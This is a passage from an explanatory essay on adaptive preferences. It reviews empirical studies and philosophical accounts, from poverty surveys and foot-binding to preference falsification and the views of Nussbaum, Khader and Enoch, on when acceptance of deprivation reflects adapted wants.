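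"Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?" reports that people who thought they had done badly on a task expected a future top score to make them less happy than other participants expected. In some of the experiments, the researchers then gave everyone a top score, and those who had first failed were just as pleased as the rest, so they had underrated something they thought they were unlikely to get.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to the fable, and because the feedback was random, earlier differences in taste can't explain the result. But the participants were predicting their feelings, not ranking options. The fox comes to prefer going without the grapes, whereas someone who expects only mild pleasure from a top score would presumably still choose it over a poor one. The goal also remained open, since participants could still do well after a bad practice round. All six experiments come from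 a single team, so they do not yet have the kind of support the corrected free-choice studies have.

People can also give up a goal and still think it was worth having. *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up*, in Nautilus, reports on a review of 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they meet obstacles. The review concludes that changing course is often a better response than persisting, which supports Enoch's point that adapting is often a good idea.

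Prohibiting something can make people want it more or less. Brehm later argued that people who feel their freedom is under threat want the forbidden thing more, a response he called reactance, which is similar to Elster's counteradaptive wants. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons proposed that the outcome depends on whether the restriction is final. They told participants that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce them, and others read that it probably would but might still decide not to. Compared with people who read only the recommendation, those who read that the change was certain supported it more, and those who read that it might not happen supported it less.

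If this pattern extends beyond speed limits, people will tend to accept a custom while it seems permanent and resent it once it seems open to change. Complaints might then increase as conditions improve, and an observer who took the earlier silence for contentment would misread both periods. The experiment measured only what people said shortly after reading about a policy, so it can't show that decades under a fixed rule have the same effect, or that the resulting approval is more than resignation.

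### Whether poor people ask for less

Poverty researchers have a practical reason to look for adaptive preferences. In the consensual approach, they ask the public which goods nobody should have to go without, and then count as poor those who can't afford several of them. If poor people have learned to expect little, they will name fewer necessities and the standard will be too low.

Nandy and Pomati (2014), in *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty*, looked for this effect in a 2006 survey of 17,511 households in Benin, a low-income country in West Africa. Interviewers asked one adult in each household which of 26 items were essential for a decent standard of living. Twenty-two items were each chosen by more than half of the respondents. Drinking water ranked highest at 84 per cent, but 77 per cent also chose electricity and 59 per cent chose being able to buy a television.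 Respondents also said how far their household's needs were met for 16 of the 22 items. Almost half said their need for electricity was not met at all, so many people considered electricity essential even though they did not have it.

Nandy and Pomati then compared people who reported at least four such unmet needs with people who reported none. After allowing for age, sex, wealth and whether people lived in a town or the countryside, the deprived group was about 10 per cent more likely to call the items essential. In item-by-item comparisons, deprived people were significantly more likely to call the item essential in 254 of 256 tests. Going without an item seems, if anything, to have made people more aware that they needed it.

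This is strong evidence against the idea that the poor in general have a low opinion of what a decent life requires, but it does not rule out other kinds of adaptation. The respondents were judging a standard of living, not saying what they wanted for themselves. The woman who eats last might well agree that three meals a day are essential and still refuse a second helping. The survey also recorded one adult's answers for the whole household, so Nandy and Pomati could not compare what husbands and wives received.

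Another difficulty is that Nandy and Pomati identified deprived people by the respondents' own statements that their needs were not met. Someone who has stopped wanting shoes may say that her need for shoes is satisfied, and the analysis then counts her among those who have enough. Among the poorest fifth of households, as measured by possessions and services such as piped water, 24 per cent of respondents reported no wholly unmet need on any of the sixteen items. Some of them may have been managing tolerably, and Nandy and Pomati doubt that the wealth measure is accurate. But people with adapted wants would likely be in this group, and the main comparison would count them as not deprived.

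The studies from other countries that Nandy and Pomati review give mixed results. In Sweden, Björn Halleröd found that people with low incomes were more likely to say they did not want various goods, and that they lowered their aspirations further the longer their difficulties lasted. He described part of this evidence as weak. Swiss researchers found signs of adaptation among the poor in some measures, but little or none in the overall indexes of deprivation. In South Africa, people who owned an item were more likely to call it a necessity than people who lacked it. Yet those who lacked it mostly said they couldn't afford it, not that they didn't want it. In such data, beliefs about necessity may also affect ownership, because people who think something is necessary will make more effort to buy it.

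### Widows and school leavers

Sen's best-known evidence concerns health. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the district of Singur, near Calcutta. R. B. Lal and S. C. Seal published the results in 1949, and Sen later drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers. Among the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen then looked at "indifferent" health alone, since illness has clearer medical standards, and found that 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows gave that answer.

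Widows in rural Bengal were among the most deprived people in a region that had just been through a famine, so it's hard to believe that nearly all of them were well. Sen concluded that they had come to accept their condition and no longer saw it as a reason to complain. The percentages, however, are based only on what people said about themselves. A widow may have thought that aches and weakness were normal for someone in her position, or that it was improper to mention them to an interviewer. A widower may have noticed his ailments more after losing the person who used to nurse him. None of these explanations implies that the widows preferred poor health. Sen's figures are a good reason not to measure people's health by asking how they feel, but they are much weaker evidence that deprivation changes what people want.

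LibreTexts reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, whether they chose to depended heavily on past deprivation and experience of inequality. Their aspirations also varied with their social background. Burchardt considered such a systematic influence a form of injustice. This pattern doesn't prove sour grapes, because a young person from a poor family may still want to go to university but decide that her family needs her wages now.

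*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) examines this ambiguity through a project on young people in Britain who had rejected higher education. The article distinguishes adaptation in the means of achieving well-being from adaptation in its ends. One school leaver might want the same sort of life as his friends at university but have concluded that a degree would not get it for him. Another might want a different life, perhaps working with engines, and have no use for a degree. Only the second has adapted his ends, and only if he once wanted the life his friends want.

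David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies in 2009 and concluded that it gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was often hard to interpret. The studies from Benin and South Africa are consistent with his conclusion. Deprivation seems to influence what people aim for, but most poor people researchers have asked still want the ordinary goods they lack.

### Whether the disadvantaged defend the system most

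Adaptation might also affect what people think of their society as a whole. In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see the existing order as fair, even when it works against them, an idea called system justification. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested a related prediction in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, using political outcomes for which the participants were not responsible. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave voters different information about how likely each candidate was to win. Supporters of both parties rated either candidate's victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed. They showed "sour grapes" by cooling towards their own candidate when he seemed less likely to win, and "sweet lemons" by warming to the opponent when he seemed more likely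 to win.

Those shifts need not be larger among people at the bottom of society, but in 2003 Jost and colleagues argued that the disadvantaged sometimes defend the system more strongly than anyone else, because they have the most dissonance to reduce. They supported this with American surveys. In one, low-income people were more willing than richer people to accept limits on the right to criticise the government. In another, poorer respondents were more likely to think that large income differences are necessary to make people work hard.

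In 2013 Mark Brandt tested the claim on a much larger sample, using two long-running sets of American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together covered 151,794 people. He compared trust in government and other institutions across income, education, social class, race and gender. On average, disadvantaged people trusted these institutions no more than advantaged people did, and in many comparisons they trusted them less. The theory implied that the predicted pattern would appear where inequality was greater or civil liberties stronger, but Brandt found little evidence of this. He concluded that the effect was not robust.

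This is strong evidence against the idea that oppressed people are typically the most loyal supporters of the system that oppresses them. But the argument about adaptive preferences doesn't depend on that claim. If a poor woman rates her society 5 out of 10 but would have rated it 2 had she grown up with better options, her approval has adapted, even if her rich neighbour rates it 7. Surveys that compare groups at one time can't show what rating she would have given. They also don't measure preferences directly, since someone may trust the government and still want a very different distribution of wealth.

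### Contentment is not the same as preference

People can also get used to their circumstances without changing their preferences, as Enoch's colostomy patients did. Confusing adapted feelings with adapted preferences makes adapted preferences look far more common than the evidence warrants. For example, the Benin paper cites Burchardt's finding that people whose incomes had risen over several years were no more satisfied than people whose incomes had stayed the same. They had become used to having more, but that doesn't mean they were indifferent to losing it. Those whose incomes had fallen remained less satisfied, so at least in this British sample, people adapted to gains more readily than to losses.

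Illness is the best-studied example. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, reports that people with disabilities say they are nearly as happy as people without disabilities, who tend to imagine that such a life would be miserable. Patients also usually rate their own health higher than healthy people do when imagining themselves in the same condition. One reason seems to be that healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt.

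Jølstad's list of the ways patients adapt, taken from Paul Menzel and colleagues, includes learning new skills, taking up other activities, setting new goals, lowering one's expectations and denying that anything is wrong. A man who loses the use of his legs may become an expert wheelchair user, change his job and enjoy his life as much as before, without thinking that walking is not worth having. If he instead convinces himself that walking was always overrated, he is much closer to the fox. Polly Mitchell argues that adaptation to illness mostly does not involve adaptive preferences, and that health services should be careful not to dismiss what patients say about their own lives.

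To learn whether a contented patient would rather be well, health economists use a method called the time trade-off, in which she says how many years of life she would give up to spend the remaining ones in full health. If she describes a happy life but would still give up two years of it for a cure, she has adapted her feelings but not her preference. If she wouldn't give up a single day, she may not want the cure, or she may want it but value every day of life more. Some philosophers would add that refusing a cure need not be a mistake, because they think a disability is a different way of living and not a worse one.

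The same question is useful outside medicine. If an interviewer asks the woman who eats last whether she is happy, he will learn only how she feels. To learn more, he would have to ask whether she would want a full plate if there were no penalty for taking it, and she would have to believe there would be none.

Adaptation of either kind has limits. Jølstad points out that people with chronic pain keep suffering from it for a long time, and that patients with depression rate their condition as worse than the general public does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people get used to a steady situation by no longer paying attention to it, which pain and depression prevent them from doing. So when patients with one illness report that they live well and patients with another do not, the difference is evidence about the illnesses, even though both groups have had the same reasons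 to make the best of things.

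## Acceptance that is a bargain, a convention or a public front

People can also uphold a custom that harms them without having an adaptive preference, because their own ranking of the options has not changed. A woman may follow a custom because her other options are worse. A family may follow one because it cannot safely stop until its neighbours do. Other people defend a custom in public but dislike it in private, sometimes because they wrongly believe that everyone else approves.

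### The best of bad options

In a passage of *On Liberty* reprinted in *Mill's "Harm Principle"*, Mill calls Mormon polygamy "a mere riveting of the chains of one half of the community". He then says that the wives enter it as voluntarily as women enter any other marriage. He explains that the customs of the world teach women "to think marriage the one thing needful", so many would understandably rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all.

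As in Enoch's example of the Mormon woman, it matters which alternatives a woman prefers polygamy to. In his remark, Mill compares it only with staying single, and a woman can prefer polygamy to being single and still detest it.

But Mill's sentence also contains a different explanation. If a woman marries because single women in her community have no income or standing, her circumstances have limited her options without changing her values. If she marries because she has learned to think marriage "the one thing needful", custom has shaped the standard by which she judges polygamy the better choice. Her preference could then be sincere and stable, and still owe a good deal to the arrangement it favours.

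Enoch suggests that Mill may have been challenging his own readers. If they thought a Mormon wife's consent was worth little because she had no better option, they had to ask whether the same was true of Christian wives in England. Enoch also remarks that taking away a woman's best available option, without changing the conditions that make it her best, adds insult to injury.

In *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988), the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti extends this kind of choice into a general account of women's lives under male dominance. She argues that each society has its own "patriarchal bargain", a set of rules that men and women both go along with but may also contest. Women bargain from the weaker position, and they plan within the rules to get as much security as they can.

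Her evidence that women are bargaining comes from places where the terms changed. On an irrigation scheme in the Gambia, planners gave land and credit for rice only to men, assuming their wives would work the fields for nothing. The women, who by custom had their own crops, refused. Husbands had to pay them wages or lend them an irrigated plot. In the rainy season, when the women could grow their own rice in the swamps, the men had to wait for their labour. On a similar scheme in Kenya, women lost their plots and had no control over their husbands' earnings, and many left their husbands.

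Kandiyoti contrasts these women with wives under what she calls classic patriarchy, found in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, India and China. A girl marries young and moves into a household headed by her husband's father, where she must obey the men and her mother-in-law. She gains a secure place only by having sons, whose wives will later have to obey her. Women in this position often follow rules that lower the value of their own work, because they expect to benefit later and would lose their claim to protection if they broke the rules.

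These women can have strong reasons to oppose reform. When young men in China began to escape their parents' control, a woman who had served her mother-in-law for years could no longer count on being served herself. Kandiyoti cites the anthropologist Margery Wolf's finding that suicide had been most common among young women, especially new brides, but rose sharply among women over 45 from the 1930s. Many Iranian women supported Ayatollah Khomeini's calls to keep women at home. Kandiyoti interprets this as an attempt to hold men to their side of the exchange when women had few other sources of security. A woman who veils for this reason prefers having both the veil and protection to having neither, but we can't tell from this whether she would still veil if she had a secure income of her own.

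Kandiyoti also says that the prospect of inheriting an older woman's authority encourages women to internalise the system thoroughly, and that patriarchal bargains shape unconscious parts of how women see themselves. Her Chinese evidence fits internalisation as well as it fits calculation, since the older women lost respect as well as the help of their daughters-in-law, and they may have believed in the system.

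### A custom no family can leave alone

Sometimes people can have the option they want only if others choose it too. The political scientist Gerry Mackie used this idea to explain foot-binding in China and female genital cutting in Africa. When a girl was about six to eight, foot-binders folded her four smaller toes under her foot and wrapped it tightly, day and night, to mould it into a pointed shape about four inches long. Binding was extremely painful and left many women largely housebound. Infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, involves cutting away much of a girl's external genitals and closing the wound except for a small opening.

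Mothers mostly had these things done to daughters they loved. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that they did so because a girl could not make a proper marriage otherwise. Suppose that two families, the Lis and the Wangs, each have a son and a daughter and hope to marry them to each other. Each family either keeps the custom, which means binding its daughter's feet and insisting on a bound bride for its son, or gives it up. The numbers are invented, with the Lis' result first:

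| | The Wangs give it up | The Wangs keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **The Lis give it up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **The Lis keep it** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Lis and the Wangs both keep footbinding, their children marry but the daughters are crippled. If both give it up, the children still marry and the daughters can walk. If only one family gives it up, nobody marries, which both families consider the worst result. So if each family expects the other to continue, each does better by continuing too, and both can go on binding feet for generations although both would rather stop.

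Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once both families have stopped, neither is tempted to cheat, because it would gain nothing by secretly binding a daughter's feet. Mackie thinks this is why such a custom can last for centuries and then disappear quickly and for good.

In his account, the practice began with emperors who had thousands of women and had reason to hobble them to ensure their fidelity. Families hoping to marry their daughters upwards copied the palace, the families below copied them, and the practice spread until even families with no prospect of a rich match needed it. He compares this to a theatre where the front row stands up, everyone behind must stand to see the stage, and eventually nobody remembers that audiences can sit.

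With many families, a certain number must stop before the others would be better off stopping too. Mackie draws this as a diagram, and the invented numbers below follow the same pattern. They show how good each choice is for one family, depending on how many of 100 other families have given up footbinding, before and after a campaign teaching people about its harms.

| Others who have stopped | Bind, before | Don't bind, before | Bind, after | Don't bind, after |
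|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| 10 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −6. A group in which each family has more than 20 others to marry among is better off than when everyone bound, but each family in it would still gain by going back to binding, so the group must hold its members to a promise. If the group then persuades the public that binding is worse than people thought, the number of families that must stop before stopping is the better choice for every family falls from 30 to 10. The group is already larger than that, so the remaining families now have their own reasons to stop.

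Mackie finds these steps in the history of foot-binding. The Manchu rulers of China tried to abolish it in 1665 with severe penalties and failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, an idea they took from American campaigns against alcohol. In 1897 Chinese reformers set up their own society, which eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world did not practise it. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

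In a later chapter on Senegal, Mackie reported that villagers had devised a similar pledge against genital cutting without having heard of his theory. He described its success in the village of Malicounda as unequivocal, although he had a stake in the result. UC San Diego quotes him as saying that parents cut their daughters out of love and will stop for the same reason.

The clearest sign that people are trapped in a convention is that they want it to end but follow it anyway. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Sixty per cent of the women thought genital cutting should be abolished, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26 per cent held both positions. The survey's author wrote that "no one dares to be the first to abandon it."

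In countries where female genital cutting is common, nearly two-thirds of the population support ending it, according to UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), a joint statement by the heads of six United Nations bodies. The World Economic Forum's *Female genital mutilation will take centuries to eradicate, U.N. says* (2020) put the figure for women at seven in ten. Because national figures include women from groups that don't practise cutting, the views of women who had undergone it are more telling, and half of them wanted it to stop.

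These surveys count against the idea that women in these countries have generally come to prefer cutting, and against the simplest version of Mackie's model, in which everyone ranks the outcomes the same way. Half of the women who have been cut don't say they want the practice to end. Some of them may fear the consequences for their daughters, but others may value cutting. Some of those who tell an interviewer that it should stop may be giving the answer they think she wants.

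Mackie himself describes women who can't judge the custom because they have nothing to compare it with. Infibulated Sudanese women told an interviewer that their urination was normal, and that the normal time was about fifteen minutes. Mackie calls this a belief trap. A mother who believes that an uncut daughter will be barren or promiscuous would have to risk her daughter's future to find out otherwise. She may prefer to cut her daughter even if everyone else stopped. If so, she has mistaken beliefs that the custom keeps her from testing, and the payoff table doesn't describe her.

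The anthropologist Hill Gates raised a different objection, which Mackie discusses in a footnote. Hardly any of the people she surveyed in China remembered hearing propaganda against foot-binding. She found that binding was more common where girls could work sitting down, for example making textiles, and she argued that it declined as factory goods replaced what they made at home. On this view, parents stopped because a daughter who could walk had become more useful, whatever their neighbours did. Mackie replies that reformers may have influenced villagers indirectly and that families openly weighed a good marriage against the need for labour. He also points out that foot-binding disappeared permanently while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

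Charles Efferson and colleagues tested the model in Sudan in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015). If families must match their neighbours, we would expect nearly all families in a community to cut their daughters, or almost none. But across 45 communities in the state of Gezira, the researchers found rates ranging from low to high with no clear gap. This suggests that many families were deciding according to their own values. A defender of Mackie could answer that one community may contain several circles of families who marry among themselves, each with its own convention.

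In parts of Senegal and the Gambia, cutting seems to matter less for marriage than for acceptance by other women, especially the older women a young wife will live with. A mother there would still find it hard to stop alone, but a pledge between parents of sons and parents of daughters would not solve this, because it would leave out the grandmothers.

### Saying one thing and wanting another

In Mackie's model, families know what the others want but can't act on it alone. In practice, people often don't know what others want. One researcher interviewed educated Sudanese men and women, and each sex blamed the other for keeping up the practice of sewing women closed again after childbirth. But according to UNICEF's *Engaging Boys and Men to End Female Genital Mutilation* (2023), boys and men in practising communities are at least as likely as girls and women to oppose cutting in most countries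 with data. Francesca Moneti, a UNICEF specialist quoted in UN News' *Majority oppose female genital mutilation in countries where practice persists*, said that people often hide their wish to see cutting end.

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly claim to want something other than what they privately want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that three things influence what a person says: the outcome she would like, her reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. Because one voice rarely changes the outcome, she mostly weighs her reputation against her wish to be honest. The more people defend a custom, the more she risks by criticising it.

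Kuran had already used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he imagines a society of ten people, each of whom will oppose the government openly once a certain percentage of the public does so. Two such societies might look like this:

- Society A: 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100
- Society B: 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

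In society A, one of the ten people protests whatever the others do. Nobody else will join at 10 per cent, so the government appears to have the support of the other nine. In society B, the second person needs only 10 per cent, so she joins in. Opposition is now 20 per cent, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine people are protesting. The two societies differ by a small change in one person's courage or anger, which nobody can see beforehand. Near-unanimous approval of a custom may therefore be poor evidence of what people want, even if it is good evidence of what they will say.

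Kuran adds that preference falsification can change private opinion over time. If nobody criticises a custom aloud, children grow up without hearing the case against it. They may then sincerely approve of a custom their parents only pretended to approve of, because the alternative doesn't occur to them.

The political scientist James Scott was more doubtful that subordinate people come to believe what they say in front of the powerful. *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) contrasts the "public transcript", how they speak and act before their superiors, with the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. Scott retells a story by Mary Livermore, a New England governess on a plantation in the American South before the Civil War. Aggy, the enslaved cook, was always deferential to her owners. But after the master had beaten her daughter and left, Aggy told Livermore that a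 day was coming when white people's blood would run like a river. If Livermore had not been in the kitchen, she might have taken Aggy's manner for contentment.

Scott thought scholars often make this mistake because they rely on records the powerful wrote or on conversations the powerful could overhear. But he allowed that people may come to accept their subordination if many of them can expect to hold power some day, or if their superiors isolate them and watch them so closely that they have nowhere to talk freely. The young wife in Kandiyoti's account meets the first condition, since she can expect to become a mother-in-law, and she may come close to meeting the second if she has no friends or relatives in her husband's village.

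Hidden complaints also need interpreting. A wife who curses her mother-in-law at the well may object to her in particular, or to the rule that wives must obey their mothers-in-law. If she looks forward to ruling her own daughters-in-law, she has not rejected the custom.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured how far Saudi men misjudged one another's views on women working. At the time, custom gave a husband the final word on whether his wife took a job. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in his group had said yes. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

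About 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 63 per cent of their group did. Almost three-quarters of the men underestimated the support in their group. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, and offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs.

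| | Men who did not learn the true figure | Men who did |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wives up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

Because the men who learned the figure were chosen at random, the information must have caused the difference in sign-ups. These men learned only what men like themselves already thought, and were given no new argument for women's work. The later figures come from the husbands' own reports, and the researchers found no clear increase in the number of wives who had a job outside the home. The experiment concerns what husbands will allow, so it doesn't show what their wives wanted. It does show that a custom can have much less support than the people who keep it think. Some of the men may have been hiding their views, while others may never have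 discussed the matter with their neighbours.

### Telling them apart from adaptation

The woman who eats last might be doing any of these things. She may give up food to keep her husband's protection, or because her daughters would find it harder to marry if she ate more. She may also tell visitors the custom is right but complain about it to her sister. Finding out would require knowing what she says when it is safe to be frank and what it would take for her to stop eating last.

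| If her acceptance is | In confidence she would say | She would stop if |
|---|---|---|
| A bargain | It costs me a lot, but I would lose more by refusing | She alone got the same security in another way |
| A convention | I wish we would all stop | Enough other families committed themselves to stopping |
| A public front | I have never liked it | She could do so unobserved, or enough others spoke out |
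| An adaptive preference | I would not want a full plate even if it cost me nothing | She came to see the plate, or herself, differently |

The timing of change can also help tell these apart. Acceptance that is a bargain should fade one household at a time, as women get land, wages or a way out. A convention should end across whole circles of families that intermarry, and should not return. Where acceptance is a public front, public opinion can turn in weeks without anyone having heard a new argument, and many people will say afterwards that they had always held the new view. Some of them will be falsifying their preferences again, this time in favour of the winning side.

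However, rapid change does not prove that people had kept their old ranking, because Elster's adaptive preferences can also reverse when new options appear. A woman who starts to eat her fill as soon as nobody minds may have wanted to all along, or she may have begun to want it when it became possible. The best evidence is therefore what people said in confidence before anything changed. For foot-binding, Mackie cites the missionary Justus Doolittle, who reported in 1865, a generation before the custom collapsed, that some Chinese people thought it useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly.

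The answer may also differ between generations of one family. A grandmother may have eaten last to avoid losing her home and, because it was the safest thing to say, told her daughter that good wives eat last. The daughter may have half believed her. The granddaughter, who has heard no other view and could now eat as much as she liked without penalty, may still take the small plate and think it right.

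## Which adapted preferences should be discounted

Everyone has limited options, and people often come to like what they can have. A boy who longs to fly like a bird gives up the wish as he grows older, which spares him a lifetime of frustration. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a lesbian living in Britain in 2012, two years before same-sex couples could marry there, comes to prefer staying unmarried to marrying the woman she loves. Both changed their preferences because they could not have what they gave up. Hardly anyone would discount the boy's change of heart, but the woman's would have been a poor argument for keeping the law. Anyone who discounts preferences just because they are adapted has to discount both, along with many people's preferences about jobs, homes and friends.

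Philosophers have therefore looked for a further feature to decide which adapted preferences to discount. Some look at what the preference is for, such as going hungry (a content account), and others look at how the person acquired it (a history account).

Whether to discount a preference also depends on what we use it as evidence for. The chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice* separates preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's own well-being from preferences that are unreliable guides to justice. A wheelchair user who lives contentedly in a town without ramps may be right that her life goes well, and may be sensible not to mind the lack of ramps, but her contentment is a bad reason for the town not to build them. The chapter treats all adaptive preferences as falling short of autonomy, but calls them irrational only if they mislead people about their own well-being. Breakey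 (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends people who scale back their desires to fit what is possible. He thinks the resulting preferences can be autonomous and can give the person reasons to act, but that we may still be cautious about letting them play certain roles in politics.

### Preferences for going without

Martha Nussbaum's examples of Vasanti and Jayamma, whose stories she tells at length in *Women and Human Development*, have shaped much of the debate about content. Vasanti's husband drank, gambled away the household's money and beat her, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually went back to her own family. Her brothers lent her money to start earning a living, and she repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation of poor working women.

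Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them. She did the housework and supported the children from her wages, while her husband spent much of his own on himself. She didn't protest any of this, because she thought it was simply how things were.

In both cases, what the woman complained about depended on what she had learned to expect. A government that asked either of them whether she was satisfied would have learned little about whether she was getting what she was owed. Nussbaum argues that some of people's preferences are a bad basis for policy, and that governments should work instead from a list of central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, move about without fear of violence, get an education and take part in politics. She admits that many women throughout history have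 not wanted some of these things for themselves, so the list goes against their preferences as well as men's. To limit paternalism, she asks governments to provide these opportunities and let each person decide whether to use them. A government that followed her list would make sure Vasanti could leave her husband safely, but would not order her to go.

Nussbaum uses these examples without defining an adaptive preference. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, tries to work out the definition behind them. Adjusting to one's limits can't be enough to make a preference adaptive, because Nussbaum thinks we should encourage some adjustments, such as when the boy stops wanting to fly. She says we need "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to tell which ones. Terlazzo infers that, on the broadest reading, a preference is adaptive if the person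 who has it fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list. In all of Nussbaum's examples, this failure also results from unjust deprivation, so a narrower definition would require that too.

The two definitions give different results for a wealthy, well-educated hermit who sees no value in politics or company. His preference for solitude is adaptive on the broad definition but not on the narrow one, because he was never deprived of anything. To apply the narrow definition, then, we have to know his history as well as what he prefers.

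Terlazzo's main objection is that the broad definition is disrespectful. The definition is a form of perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. She argues that a perfectionist state could disrespect its citizens in two ways. It could force them to live by the list, stopping them from acting on their own convictions. Nussbaum avoids this by asking only for opportunities. But a state could also refuse to recognise the value of convictions that conflict with the list. If a woman believes on religious grounds that politics is not for her, Nussbaum's state will let her not vote, but will treat her belief as a defect in her rather than as one of many reasonable views about how to live. Nussbaum later abandoned perfectionism and defended the list as something people with different ideas of the good life could all accept, but Terlazzo thinks her treatment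 of adaptive preferences still depends on perfectionism.

This objection seems hard to meet completely if we still discount preferences because of their content. If we say that Jayamma was wrong to accept lower pay for heavier work, we are ranking our view of her situation above hers. The objection is strongest when people have rejected good alternatives, and weakest when, like Jayamma, they had no real chance to form another view.

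Serene Khader gave a more explicit definition in her 2011 book. In her view, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and we would not expect them to have formed it in better conditions. The woman who eats last meets all three requirements, provided that she would have wanted enough to eat had she grown up where wives were not expected to go short. A monk who fasts beside a full larder may not be flourishing physically, but he didn't acquire his preference through deprivation. The would-be composer's preference isn't adaptive on this definition, because a person can flourish as a philosopher.

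Khader's last requirement depends on her assumption that people generally want to flourish and will tend towards it given the chance. She sets the threshold low, at basic flourishing, and wants people from different cultures to work out together what that includes. She also avoids saying that women with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, because many plan and bargain skilfully within their limits. Her definition only identifies preferences worth looking into, and she adds a procedure for development workers who encounter them.

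### The Angel in the House

Severe hunger is so plainly bad that it makes content accounts look more convincing than they are. Pettigrew tests them with a milder form of self-denial, taken from Virginia Woolf's essay "Professions for Women". Woolf describes a phantom she calls the Angel in the House, who haunted her when she tried to write critically about a man's book. The Angel is charming and wholly unselfish. She takes the worst piece of the chicken and the coldest seat in the room, and has no wishes of her own because she is always attending to other people's.

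Pettigrew asks us to imagine the Angel's preferences in a man who grew up in a fairly equal society, had a balanced upbringing and thought carefully about how to live. We might find him strange, but we would almost admire him, and we would not doubt that his choices were his own. If the same preferences trouble us in the Angel, it must be because of how she came to have them.

Khader's definition can separate the Angel from the man, because only the Angel grew up in conditions that pushed her towards self-denial. But this works only if the Angel's life falls below the threshold of basic flourishing. A chicken leg is enough to eat, and a draught does little harm, so Khader would have to say that what she lacks is a wish of her own. The man would then be below the threshold too. Khader can accept this and still deny that his preference is adaptive, but that would make his life much worse than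 Pettigrew's description suggests.

Enoch argues more generally that a preference's content doesn't explain why it lacks autonomy. Suppose someone uses unjust means, such as threats and lies, to make a person want something better than she wanted before. Her new preference is for a good thing, but it isn't fully her own. Enoch also imagines a woman who starves herself for her husband's benefit purely out of love, in a place where no custom encourages it and nobody expects it of her. He doesn't think this is ideal, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. He believes that any preference could be autonomous in some circumstances.

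Nussbaum and Khader could accept both examples. They object to hunger mainly because it is bad for people, and a woman can be badly off because of a choice that is entirely hers. So Enoch's argument shows that the content of a preference can't settle whether a person's choice should have the usual protection from interference, but that content may still matter when a government decides what its citizens need.

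### Preferences that injustice shaped

Enoch's own criterion concerns a preference's history, but it also requires a moral judgment. A preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who holds it shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it without reservation and it does not feel foreign to her. Enoch claims that when she acts on such a preference, she is like a pawn in someone else's game and not the author of her own life.

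He illustrates this by altering the fable. In the usual version nobody wrongs the fox, so his preference may be unreasonable, but it is no less his own. In the altered version, the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away. If the fox then stops wanting grapes, his preference has an autonomy deficit. The same distinction applies to the would-be composer. If she gives up music because she lacks the talent, and then lets someone take her instruments, that person has her full consent. If someone lied to her about her talent, her consent may not have its usual force.

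The words "in the appropriate way" are needed because an injustice can be part of a preference's history without giving us reason to discount it. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little but a piano. He learns to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and without it he might never have touched a piano, but his love of the piano seems fully his own. Enoch thinks this may be because the injustice of his confinement has nothing to do with the playing. He admits he can't give an exact rule for such cases and relies on our ability to recognise them.

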